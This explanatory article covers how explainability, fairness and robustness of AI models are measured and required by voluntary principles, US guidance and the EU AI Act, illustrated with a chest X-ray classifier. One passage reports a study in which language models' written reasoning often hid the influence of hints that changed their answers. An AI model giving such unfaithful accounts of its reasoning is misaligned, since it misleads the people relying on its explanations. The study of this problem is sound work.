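# Why explainability, fairness and robustness are required together of deployed AI models

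## What do explainability, fairness and robustness mean, and how is each measured?

Lawmakers, standards bodies and researchers ask that artificial intelligence models be explainable, fair and robust as well as accurate. Explainability is the extent to which people can find out, by any method, why a model gave an output. In most of the technical literature, fairness concerns whether a model serves some groups of people worse than others. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change. Lists of these goals often also include privacy (how little a model reveals about the people in its training data) and uncertainty quantification (how well it signals that an output may be wrong). *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) discusses all five together.

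A hospital might use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital sends the patient to a doctor for a second look if the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

### The test set and the score

To build the classifier, developers collect X-rays that radiologists have already labelled as showing pneumonia or not, and split them at random into a larger training set and a smaller test set. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs closely match the training labels. The developers use the test set only to measure accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier gets right. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that randomly splitting one collection is the usual practice. The test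 images therefore come from the same hospitals, scanners and mix of patients as the training images, so even though they are new to the classifier, they resemble many of the images it was trained on.

A benchmark is a public test set that many teams use to evaluate their models, and a model's result on it is its benchmark score. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that rankings of image classifiers carry over well from one dataset to another, but accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. When researchers retrained the leading designs from scratch on ImageNot, a noisy web collection similar in size to the standard ImageNet photographs but otherwise very different, the designs finished in the same order. For the hospital, a benchmark score of 90% is therefore decent evidence that this classifier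 beats one that scored 85%, but poor evidence that it will be right nine times in ten on the hospital's own patients. With general-purpose language models, even the rankings are unstable, since adding a few weak models to a benchmark of many tasks can reorder the top places.

### Fairness

Fairness measures keep the same test set and cut it up by group. Suppose the hospital's test set holds 1,000 X-rays of women and 1,000 of men, with these results:

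| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged | 60 | 270 |
| Pneumonia, missed | 40 | 30 |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 60 | 70 |
| No pneumonia, cleared | 840 | 630 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False-negative rate (share of the ill whom the classifier misses) | 40% | 10% |
| False-positive rate (share of the well whom it flags) | 6.7% | 10% |

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, which Cresswell writes as the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups:

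Δ = max over groups a, b of [ acc(a) − acc(b) ]

The gap here is zero, yet the classifier misses pneumonia in women four times as often as in men. Only 100 of the women had pneumonia, so the 840 women it correctly cleared far outnumber the 40 whose pneumonia it missed.

A stricter test measures the two kinds of error separately. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named it equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires that people with the same true condition have the same chance of being flagged, whatever their group.

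P(flag | group a, condition y) = P(flag | group b, condition y), for y = ill and for y = well

For patients without pneumonia, this means equal false-positive rates across groups. For patients with pneumonia, it means equal true-positive rates and therefore equal false-negative rates, since the two add up to 100%. The hospital's classifier fails both parts, with a fairness gap (the difference between groups in a chosen measure) of 30 percentage points in false-negative rates and about 3 in false-positive rates. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, but it places no requirement on how people who would default are treated. In the hospital, it would require only that patients with pneumonia have the same chance of being flagged whatever their group.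 A hospital might accept this if it considers a missed pneumonia far worse than an unnecessary second look.

The same paper rejects demographic parity, the rule that a model should flag equal shares of each group. In the table, 10% of the women and 30% of the men have pneumonia. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those shares and so violate demographic parity. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but so do some very bad ones. A classifier that never flags anybody satisfies it because the false-positive rate is 0% and the false-negative rate is 100% for both women and men. A fairness gap therefore needs to be reported with an absolute measure of performance, often worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it is least accurate. Never flagging anybody would lower worst-group accuracy from 90% to 70%, the share of men without pneumonia.

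Calibration by group concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. If the classifier gives a set of women a score of 0.7, then 70% of them should turn out to have pneumonia, and the same should hold for men and for every other score:

P(ill | score = r, group a) = P(ill | score = r, group b) = r

If 85% of the women who score 0.7 are ill but only 70% of the men are, a doctor who reads the score as a 70% chance of illness will underestimate the risk to women. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) describes a looser version of calibration, which requires only that people with the same score have the same rate of illness in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. Calibration can also be measured by degree. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) averages the difference in actual outcomes between the groups at each score, with more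 weight on scores where both groups are well represented.

A developer cannot require all of these definitions at once, because a score that is calibrated in each group generally won't satisfy equalized odds. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) argue in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* that the choice depends on the application and that no definition suits every context. They also warn that the figures can change when developers split the data differently, which is relevant here because the table includes only 100 ill women.

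All these measures use only each patient's group, true condition and model output. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they ignore the image and the workings of the model. This makes them easy to apply to a system whose maker keeps it secret. But the paper also proves that situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical figures. For example, the 30-point gap could come from a shortage of women in the training set or from worse labels on their X-rays, and it isn't possible to tell which from the gap alone.

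### Robustness

To measure robustness, an evaluator keeps the classifier fixed and changes its inputs. The most direct way is to use X-rays from another hospital, whose images differ from the training images because its scanners, routines and patients are different. Researchers call this unintended difference a natural distribution shift. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes such a test for chest X-rays. The models are trained on CheXpert and tested on ChestX-ray14, whose 112,120 images come from different hospitals and differ markedly from CheXpert's in disease prevalence, viewing position and contrast.

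Accuracy can fall sharply in a related task, detecting tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for natural shifts, includes tissue patches from five hospitals, three of them for training. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network scored 96.6% on held-back patches from the three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. The 96.6% probably overstates the network's accuracy, because those held-back patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) explains. Some of the fall may therefore be due to new slides as well as new hospitals.

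Accuracy under shift is the plainest measure of this kind of robustness, but it mixes robustness up with general skill. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The 90% model stays a point ahead on the shifted images, yet it has lost 14 points and its rival only 5, and the authors count the rival as more robust. To separate the two qualities they plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models, fitted a trend β that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and defined effective robustness as whatever a model achieves beyond the trend:

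ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. A model can have a positive ρ and still be worse, so ρ is paired with relative robustness, the change in acc₂ from a given intervention. A hospital with a single X-ray classifier has no trend line to compare it with, and will normally have to rely on the two accuracies. This may not be much of a loss, because acc₂ measures how accurate the classifier is for patients at the new hospital, whatever the trend predicted.

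Adversarial examples test something else. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. For an X-ray x with correct label y, the attacker looks for

x† = argmax L(x′, y), over all images x′ within distance ε of x

where L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to make small. The attacker, in other words, searches the images that look practically the same as the original for the one on which the classifier does worst. A widely used method, projected gradient descent, works by repetition, and *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it: nudge the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, keep the result within distance ε of the original, and go again. The measure is then accuracy on the altered test images, for a stated ε and a stated attack. Both need stating, since a classifier that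 withstands one attack may fall to another. Chest X-ray classifiers are vulnerable, though unequally so across designs, according to the literature that *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) summarises.

Robustness to natural shift and robustness to adversarial examples are different properties, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. A new scanner incidentally changes every image, often visibly, whereas an attacker deliberately picks the most harmful tiny change available. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. One exception involved neighbouring video frames that look nearly identical to a person. In one dataset of these, models with adversarial training (training on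 attacked images) beat the trend by 6.7 points on average. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those hard frames than ordinary versions. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a more favourable result in another field. The relation therefore varies by task, and it is safer to measure both. Kowald and colleagues add that the available generic "robustness scores" cover only certain types of adversarial robustness.

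### Four routes to an explanation

Every measure so far needs only the model's outputs, the correct answers and, for fairness, the groups being compared. Explainability cannot be measured from these alone, partly because the word covers several quite different activities.

One way to make a model explainable is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches its outputs. For pneumonia, this could be a table that assigns points to a few findings, such as a cloudy area in the lower lung, fever and a raised white-cell count. Lipton gives a demanding version of the standard, under which a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. He points out that a linear model with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree also fails this standard, and may be less transparent than a compact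 neural network. A model that works directly on the pixels of an X-ray will rarely meet it.

The common recourse for such models is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME approximates a classifier's behaviour around a single input without using the classifier's internals. Suppose the hospital's classifier has given an X-ray a score of 0.92.

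1. LIME divides the image into super-pixels, connected patches of similar pixels. With 50 patches, a row of 50 ones stands for the original image.
2. It makes many altered copies. In each copy it keeps a random selection of patches and grays out the rest, so that a row of ones and zeros records what remains.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and notes the score. With the lower left lung grayed out, the score might drop to 0.35.
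4. It weights each copy by closeness to the original, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two images and σ sets how quickly the weight fades. Copies with little grayed out count for most.
5. It picks a small number K of patches that best predict the scores and fits a linear model g to them, choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted error Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where f(z) is the classifier's score for a copy and z′ the copy's row of ones and zeros.
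6. It shows the patches with large positive coefficients as the parts of the image that spoke for pneumonia.

In general, the method finds the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the error from step 5 and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The result is a simple model of a complicated model, valid at best near one X-ray. Ribeiro and colleagues state two limits. If the classifier behaves erratically even close to the image, no linear model will match it. Patches also cannot represent properties of the whole image, such as the sepia tone that leads a model to label photographs "retro". They would likewise fail to reveal that an X-ray classifier relied on the overall contrast of a certain scanner. The copies are also drawn at random, so another draw can yield a different explanation, a source of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

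LIME has many relatives. Counterfactual explanations, for example, give the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations, including interventions on them to test what they do. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, which makes its role hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity as a much longer list of features and then reconstruct the original activity from that list. Only a few features are active for any one image. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) applies the technique to radiology reports, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) applies it to models for medical images more generally. A feature that is most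 active on X-rays with fluid around the lung may represent fluid, but those images are only suggestive evidence. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work on vision models that calls for controlled interventions as well. For the X-ray classifier, that would mean switching the feature off and checking whether the pneumonia score changes as it should if the feature represents fluid.

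A general-purpose language model that accepts images could do the hospital's job too, and unlike the classifier, it would write paragraphs of reasoning in plain English before giving its verdict. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. It reads like an explanation, but whether it is one depends on its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model actually computed. Nobody can read that computation directly, so researchers look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour that suggest the reasoning is unfaithful, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains.

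Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this by giving 12 models with openly available parameters 498 multiple-choice questions and adding a hint towards some answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, he checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged its influence. It did so in 39.7% of cases for the least faithful model and 89.9% for the most faithful. For hints that appealed to the user's own opinion, the rate was only 53.9%. In a hospital, for example, a remark in the request that the senior doctor suspects pneumonia could change the model's answer, while its reasoning mentions only shadows on the lung. These rates depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

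### Why explainability has no agreed measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, define interpretability, their term for explainability, as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This is hard to measure because an explanation has to match the model and also be understood by a person. A printout of all of a classifier's parameters would be perfectly faithful to the model but useless to a radiologist, who could be satisfied by a simple but false explanation about a cloudy patch. Whether an explanation is understood also depends on who is reading and how long they have, since a doctor at a bedside has seconds and an auditor has weeks. Fairness researchers can write their criteria as equations over outputs and outcomes, but a formula for a successful explanation is hard to find, because people tend to ask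 for explanations where they cannot write down everything they want from a model.

In place of a formula, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three ways of evaluating explanations, which differ in how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task, which gives the strongest evidence but is the most expensive method. For example, radiologists would diagnose patients with and without the classifier's explanations, and researchers would count the errors the radiologists caught. "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" also recommends comparing the results with how much an explanation from a human colleague would have helped.

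Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so that laypeople can take part. In forward simulation, participants see an X-ray and an explanation and predict the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to be different for the output to change. In a forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations.

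Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. It uses a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of patches in a LIME explanation or how closely its linear model matches the classifier. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

Researchers have mostly used automatic metrics in place of human studies, without validating those metrics. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds that the three-way scheme is still in use and that automatic metrics dominate. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) gathered such metrics from 362 sources and sorted them under several separate aims, including brevity, plausibility, consistency and fidelity. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability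 with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, included any kind of human study. That figure is probably too low, because their search for human studies covered only titles and abstracts. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found user evaluations in a larger share, but still only one in five.

Asking people to judge explanations is not enough by itself, because the results depend heavily on the question. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for a network's recognition of animals. For some animals, the choices matched the features that respondents had already named as important, such as an elephant's trunk. A radiologist may likewise prefer an explanation that highlights the lower lung because it agrees with medical training, and would then prefer it even if the classifier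 had relied on the corner of the film.

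## Who requires all three of a deployed model?

Researchers, expert groups and governments have called for explainability, fairness and robustness together since 2016, mostly in voluntary documents. The European Union has also written all three into law for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but those duties will not apply until December 2027.

### Voluntary principles

An early list came from FAT/ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning), a research community formed around a series of workshops. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (Diakopoulos, Friedler, Arenas and colleagues, 2016) names five principles for algorithms that make decisions about people: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Explainability here means that developers can explain the decisions, and the data behind them,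 in non-technical terms. For fairness, the document advises developers to calculate error rates separately for different groups. This is how the hospital would find out that its X-ray classifier misses pneumonia more often in women than in men.

Robustness is not on the list. The closest principle is accuracy, under which the authors ask developers to record sources of error, consider realistic worst cases and analyse how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output. That analysis could expose a classifier whose scores change sharply when an image is slightly blurred, but it might miss one that fails on another hospital's patients. The authors deliberately left some terms vague so that the principles would apply widely. They wanted developers to answer a set of questions under each principle and publish the answers at launch.

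Robustness had a heading of its own by April 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission published the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines contain seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
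- accountability

The robustness requirement covers accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and a fallback plan. Transparency includes explaining decisions in a way that suits the person concerned. Fairness covers not only error rates but also access for disabled people and the involvement of those whom a system affects. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist that organisations fill in themselves.

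In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles that also include fairness, explainability and robustness. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is meant to promote systems that are "fair, transparent, explainable, robust, secure and safe", and it includes the FAT/ML document as one of its tools.

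These lists resemble each other partly because they rest on similar ethical principles. Kowald and colleagues find that the frameworks agree on four: respect for human autonomy, fairness, explicability and prevention of harm. Fairness and explainability each have their own principle, while robustness falls under prevention of harm, alongside privacy and security. On this view, a model's makers owe people fairness and explanations more or less directly, and they owe them robustness because a model that fails in unexpected conditions can hurt someone. Kowald and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

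### How often the three occur together

Several researchers have counted how often such documents mention each theme. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, went through 84 documents and found transparency in 73 and justice or fairness in 68. Those two figures imply a minimum overlap. Even if the 11 documents without transparency all mentioned fairness, the other 57 that mentioned fairness would have to mention transparency as well:

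73 + 68 − 84 = 57

At least two thirds of the guidelines therefore contained both themes. Robustness is not among the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues report. The closest is non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, which more than half of the documents mention.

In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) sorted the contents of a smaller set of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all of them, transparency and explainability in 94%, and safety and security in 81%. By the same arithmetic, at least 75% must have included all three. This is the best available figure for all three together, although it treats "safety and security" as a stand-in for robustness. A document could count towards that theme by asking for protection against hackers, without mentioning whether a model works in new hospitals or with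 new scanners.

A later paper, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has categories closer to the three goals. One covers transparency, explainability and auditability, another covers justice, equity, fairness and non-discrimination, and a third covers reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness. The third requires systems to be verifiably safe and robust.

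The counts show that explainability, fairness and robustness often appear together, but frequency alone doesn't justify singling them out. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97% of the documents that Fjeld and colleagues reviewed, well ahead of safety and security. The counts also don't capture the significant differences that Jobin and colleagues found in how documents interpreted the same principle and what they recommended based on it. For example, two guidelines can both call for fairness when one means equal error rates and the other means wide access to the technology.

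None of these documents is binding. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* cites critics who call AI ethics in its current state "useless" and raises the question of how much power guidelines have over the industry and its developers.

### The United States

The best-known American list is in the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "explainable and interpretable" and "fair, with harmful bias managed". It includes robustness under "valid and reliable" and adversarial examples under "secure and resilient".

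NIST gives a reason for considering the characteristics together, which most of the earlier lists do not. It says that improving them one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because there are usually trade-offs between them and their importance varies with the setting. A developer who improves a model's robustness without measuring anything else may not notice a change in its fairness. This argument applies to all seven characteristics, so it supports considering all of them together more than it supports choosing any particular three.

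NIST distinguishes reducing harmful bias from achieving fairness. For example, a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups is still unfair if disabled people cannot use it. The framework attributes bias to institutions and human habits as well as to data and algorithms. It does not specify how large a fairness gap is acceptable.

Fairness has since become the most politically contested of the three goals in Washington. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. The plan did not list explainability, robustness or the characteristic about harmful bias for removal. An executive order that month directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order uses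 bias to mean political slant in a model's answers. This is separate from a difference in error rates between women and men, so a model could pass a test for either one and fail a test for the other.

American rules for particular industries are older, and they tend to divide the three goals between different laws. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the models that banks use. They asked banks to check that a model is conceptually sound, compare its forecasts with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it. They also asked banks to test whether the model is robust and stable, and how it behaves over a range of input values. The guidance therefore covered robustness fairly fully, and the demand for conceptual soundness included some explainability. Fairness between groups of borrowers was covered by other laws, chiefly the Equal Credit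 Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. A bank that uses a model to approve loans has therefore had to think about all three goals, but no single American text called for considering them together.

Guidance on medical devices comes closer to listing all three together. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration, with its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom, published ten guiding principles for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, the data should represent the device's intended patients, testing should take place under clinically relevant conditions, and users should receive clear and essential information. These correspond roughly to fairness, robustness and explainability, though information about a device falls well short of explaining why it gave a particular output. For the hospital's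 X-ray classifier, the principles identify the right tests but don't specify what results would be good enough.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, goes further by making the requirements binding and applying them to the same systems. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), summarises the risks they address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency.

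The requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III of the Act lists these uses. The European Commission's online introduction to the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Other systems are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a product that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. These laws include the one on medical devices, so a commercial pneumonia classifier would normally be high-risk.

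#### Article 10: data and bias

The Act approaches fairness mainly through data. The relevant rules are in Article 10, cited here from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider (normally the company that develops the system) must examine its training and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and the place and setting where it will be used.

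Article 10 would rule out training a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from one hospital with few female patients and selling it across Europe without considering whether the data are representative. But it does not mention equalized odds, calibration or any other fairness measure, and it does not set a maximum gap in performance between groups. Suppose that half of the training images show women, and the classifier still misses pneumonia in women four times as often as in men. A regulator could argue that this gap is a health risk the provider must reduce under the Act's general rules on risk management, but the Act does not specify by how much.

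Checking for bias requires knowing who belongs to which group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. The 2026 amendment moved that permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that make or use other AI systems. A hospital could, in principle, use its patients' ethnicity to compare miss rates across groups. It would have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete them once it had corrected the bias. Article 4a states that it does not oblige these additional organisations to look for bias.

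#### Article 13: transparency

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions that come with the system must state its purpose, the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. "When appropriate", the instructions must also include how well the system performs for specific groups.

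Under this duty, if the provider has measured separate false-negative rates for men and women, or knows that accuracy drops with a certain scanner, the hospital should be able to read about it before using the classifier. The goals are therefore connected in practice, because the hospital learns about fairness gaps and robustness figures through a transparency rule.

Article 13 is a weak requirement for explainability, however. The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider can comply with that item without explaining the output for any individual X-ray, as long as the system as a whole is transparent enough to interpret. The article does not specify whether to use interpretable models or post-hoc explanations, and it contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.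 The provider also owes this duty to the hospital, not to the patient. The patient would normally have no right to an explanation under Article 86 either, because that article covers only the uses listed in Annex III.

#### Article 15: accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. The article lists backup systems and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this.

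The article is more precise about attacks. It lists adversarial examples and tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to each. It does not list natural distribution shift. A new scanner or a different mix of patients presumably falls under "inconsistencies" in the environment, and Article 10's rule about the intended setting covers part of the problem in advance. This balance is odd for a hospital, which will encounter new scanners far more often than attackers and cannot count on defences against attacks to help with new scanners.

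The Act does not specify what level is appropriate. It requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy figures and calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 15 also contains a rule that concerns both fairness and robustness. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into its future inputs. For example, a classifier that misses pneumonia in too many women could produce records that understate how many women have it, and then learn from those records.

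#### Who fills in the blanks?

The provider decides much of what these articles leave open. Under Article 9 it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. It must also consider how the requirements interact and find "an appropriate balance". This is the closest the Act comes to treating explainability, fairness and robustness as a joint problem. If a change to the classifier halved the gap between men and women but made it less accurate at other hospitals, the provider would have to weigh the two effects itself, because the Act does not specify how much each should count.

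Legislators expected technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and officially published, is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on the quality management systems of companies that provide AI. The others were still in development.

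Standards may fill some of the gaps more easily than others. Kowald and colleagues observe that evaluators can often rely on established metrics for technical requirements such as robustness, but need ethical, legal and cultural judgement for human-centred ones. A standards committee could plausibly specify how to test a classifier on images from unfamiliar hospitals. Whether a hospital should prefer equal miss rates or equally reliable scores for men and women is less obviously a technical question.

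General-purpose language models come under a separate chapter of the Act, which already applies. Articles 10, 13 and 15 affect them only when someone builds them into a high-risk system. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models and instead pointed developers to a code of practice. Following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

### The 2026 delay

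The duties for high-risk uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures* (2026). The resulting Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July, entered into force later that month, a few days before the original deadline.

The new date for Annex III uses is 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates. According to the regulation, the dates were delayed because standards and guidance were missing and national authorities were being set up slowly, which would have made compliance more expensive than legislators intended.

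Some models will escape the duties for longer. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The recital that explains this rule does not mention retraining, which matters for classifiers because retraining can change their parameters without changing their design. The rule also gives providers a reason not to fix a fairness gap in an old model, because redesigning the model might subject them to the full set of duties.

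Product makers may get further relief, because the amendment lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases, so the exact obligations of an X-ray classifier's provider in 2028 are still uncertain.

### Do the duties ask too much?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the AI Act for "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems". She describes the amendment's changes as "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mostly given itself more time.

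The text of the law partly supports this. The requirements in Articles 13 and 15 are the same as before, and the main change to Article 10 was to move the permission to use sensitive data. A company that found the requirements impossible in 2024 will face nearly the same ones in 2027. But some of the other changes are more than "cosmetic". Machinery now falls under its own sector's rules instead of most of the AI Act, and somewhat larger companies can now use the simplified paperwork once meant for small ones.

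Whether the duties are excessive is harder to judge, because many of them depend on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently". A lenient regulator could accept a modest set of tests and a clear manual, while a strict one could demand large trials in several countries. According to the regulation, the compliance burden has been heavier than expected because of delays in standards and in setting up the bodies that will assess systems. On that account, companies struggle less with how strict the rules are than with not knowing what would satisfy them, and more time will help only if the standards are finished.

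The Commission's case for the duties begins with explainability. It argues that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they may struggle to assess whether the system has unfairly disadvantaged someone, for example in hiring or in a public benefit application. It adds that existing laws offer some protection but not enough.

The argument that checking fairness requires explainability is stronger for individuals than for groups. An auditor can measure whether a hiring model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men without knowing how the model works, and would need an explanation only to find the cause. A single rejected applicant has no error rate to measure, so she can only ask what counted against her.

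The Act may be easier to defend on the more modest ground that Articles 10, 13 and 15 require providers to look for problems and tell their customers what they found. At present, a hospital that buys a classifier may know only its overall accuracy. If it also had separate results for men and women and a list of conditions under which performance drops, it could decide for itself whether the model is good enough for its patients, even if no law defines "good enough".

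## Why is a high test score not enough?

A test score is an average over examples that resemble the training data. A high average can hide a group that the model serves badly, or a weakness that appears only under new conditions. The case for asking for fairness, robustness and explainability together runs roughly as follows:

1. A test score measures how often a model is right, on average, on data like its training data.
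2. A model with a high average can still fail particular groups, or fail when conditions change.
3. Developers can test for some of these failures but cannot list them all in advance.
4. Explanations can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.
5. Developers should therefore measure fairness and robustness directly and also make the model explainable.

Simple arithmetic shows that a model can have a good average score and still fail badly on some cases. The main dispute is whether explanations add anything that better tests could not.

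### The mismatch between scores and real costs

Lipton finds that, across the research literature, people ask for interpretability when performance on the test set does not reflect the real consequences of using a model. He infers that people who have the usual accuracy figures but still want an explanation must care about something those figures do not measure.

People who deploy a model sometimes care about a goal that is hard to turn into a number. An employer wants hiring software to find productive staff ethically and legally, but developers typically cannot optimise ethics or legality directly. Lipton adds that accuracy offers little assurance that a model's decisions do not discriminate by race, which is why demands for fairness often become demands for interpretable models.

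The mismatch can also arise because the world changes after developers collect their data. For example, shoppers' preferences shift, and borrowers learn to improve their credit scores. A borrower who gets a higher credit limit but spends the same amount will have a lower debt ratio without being more likely to repay. Using the model can also cause the change. If police send more officers wherever a model forecasts crime, they may record more crime there, and those records feed the next forecast. Similarly, in Lipton's medical example, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had received extra care.

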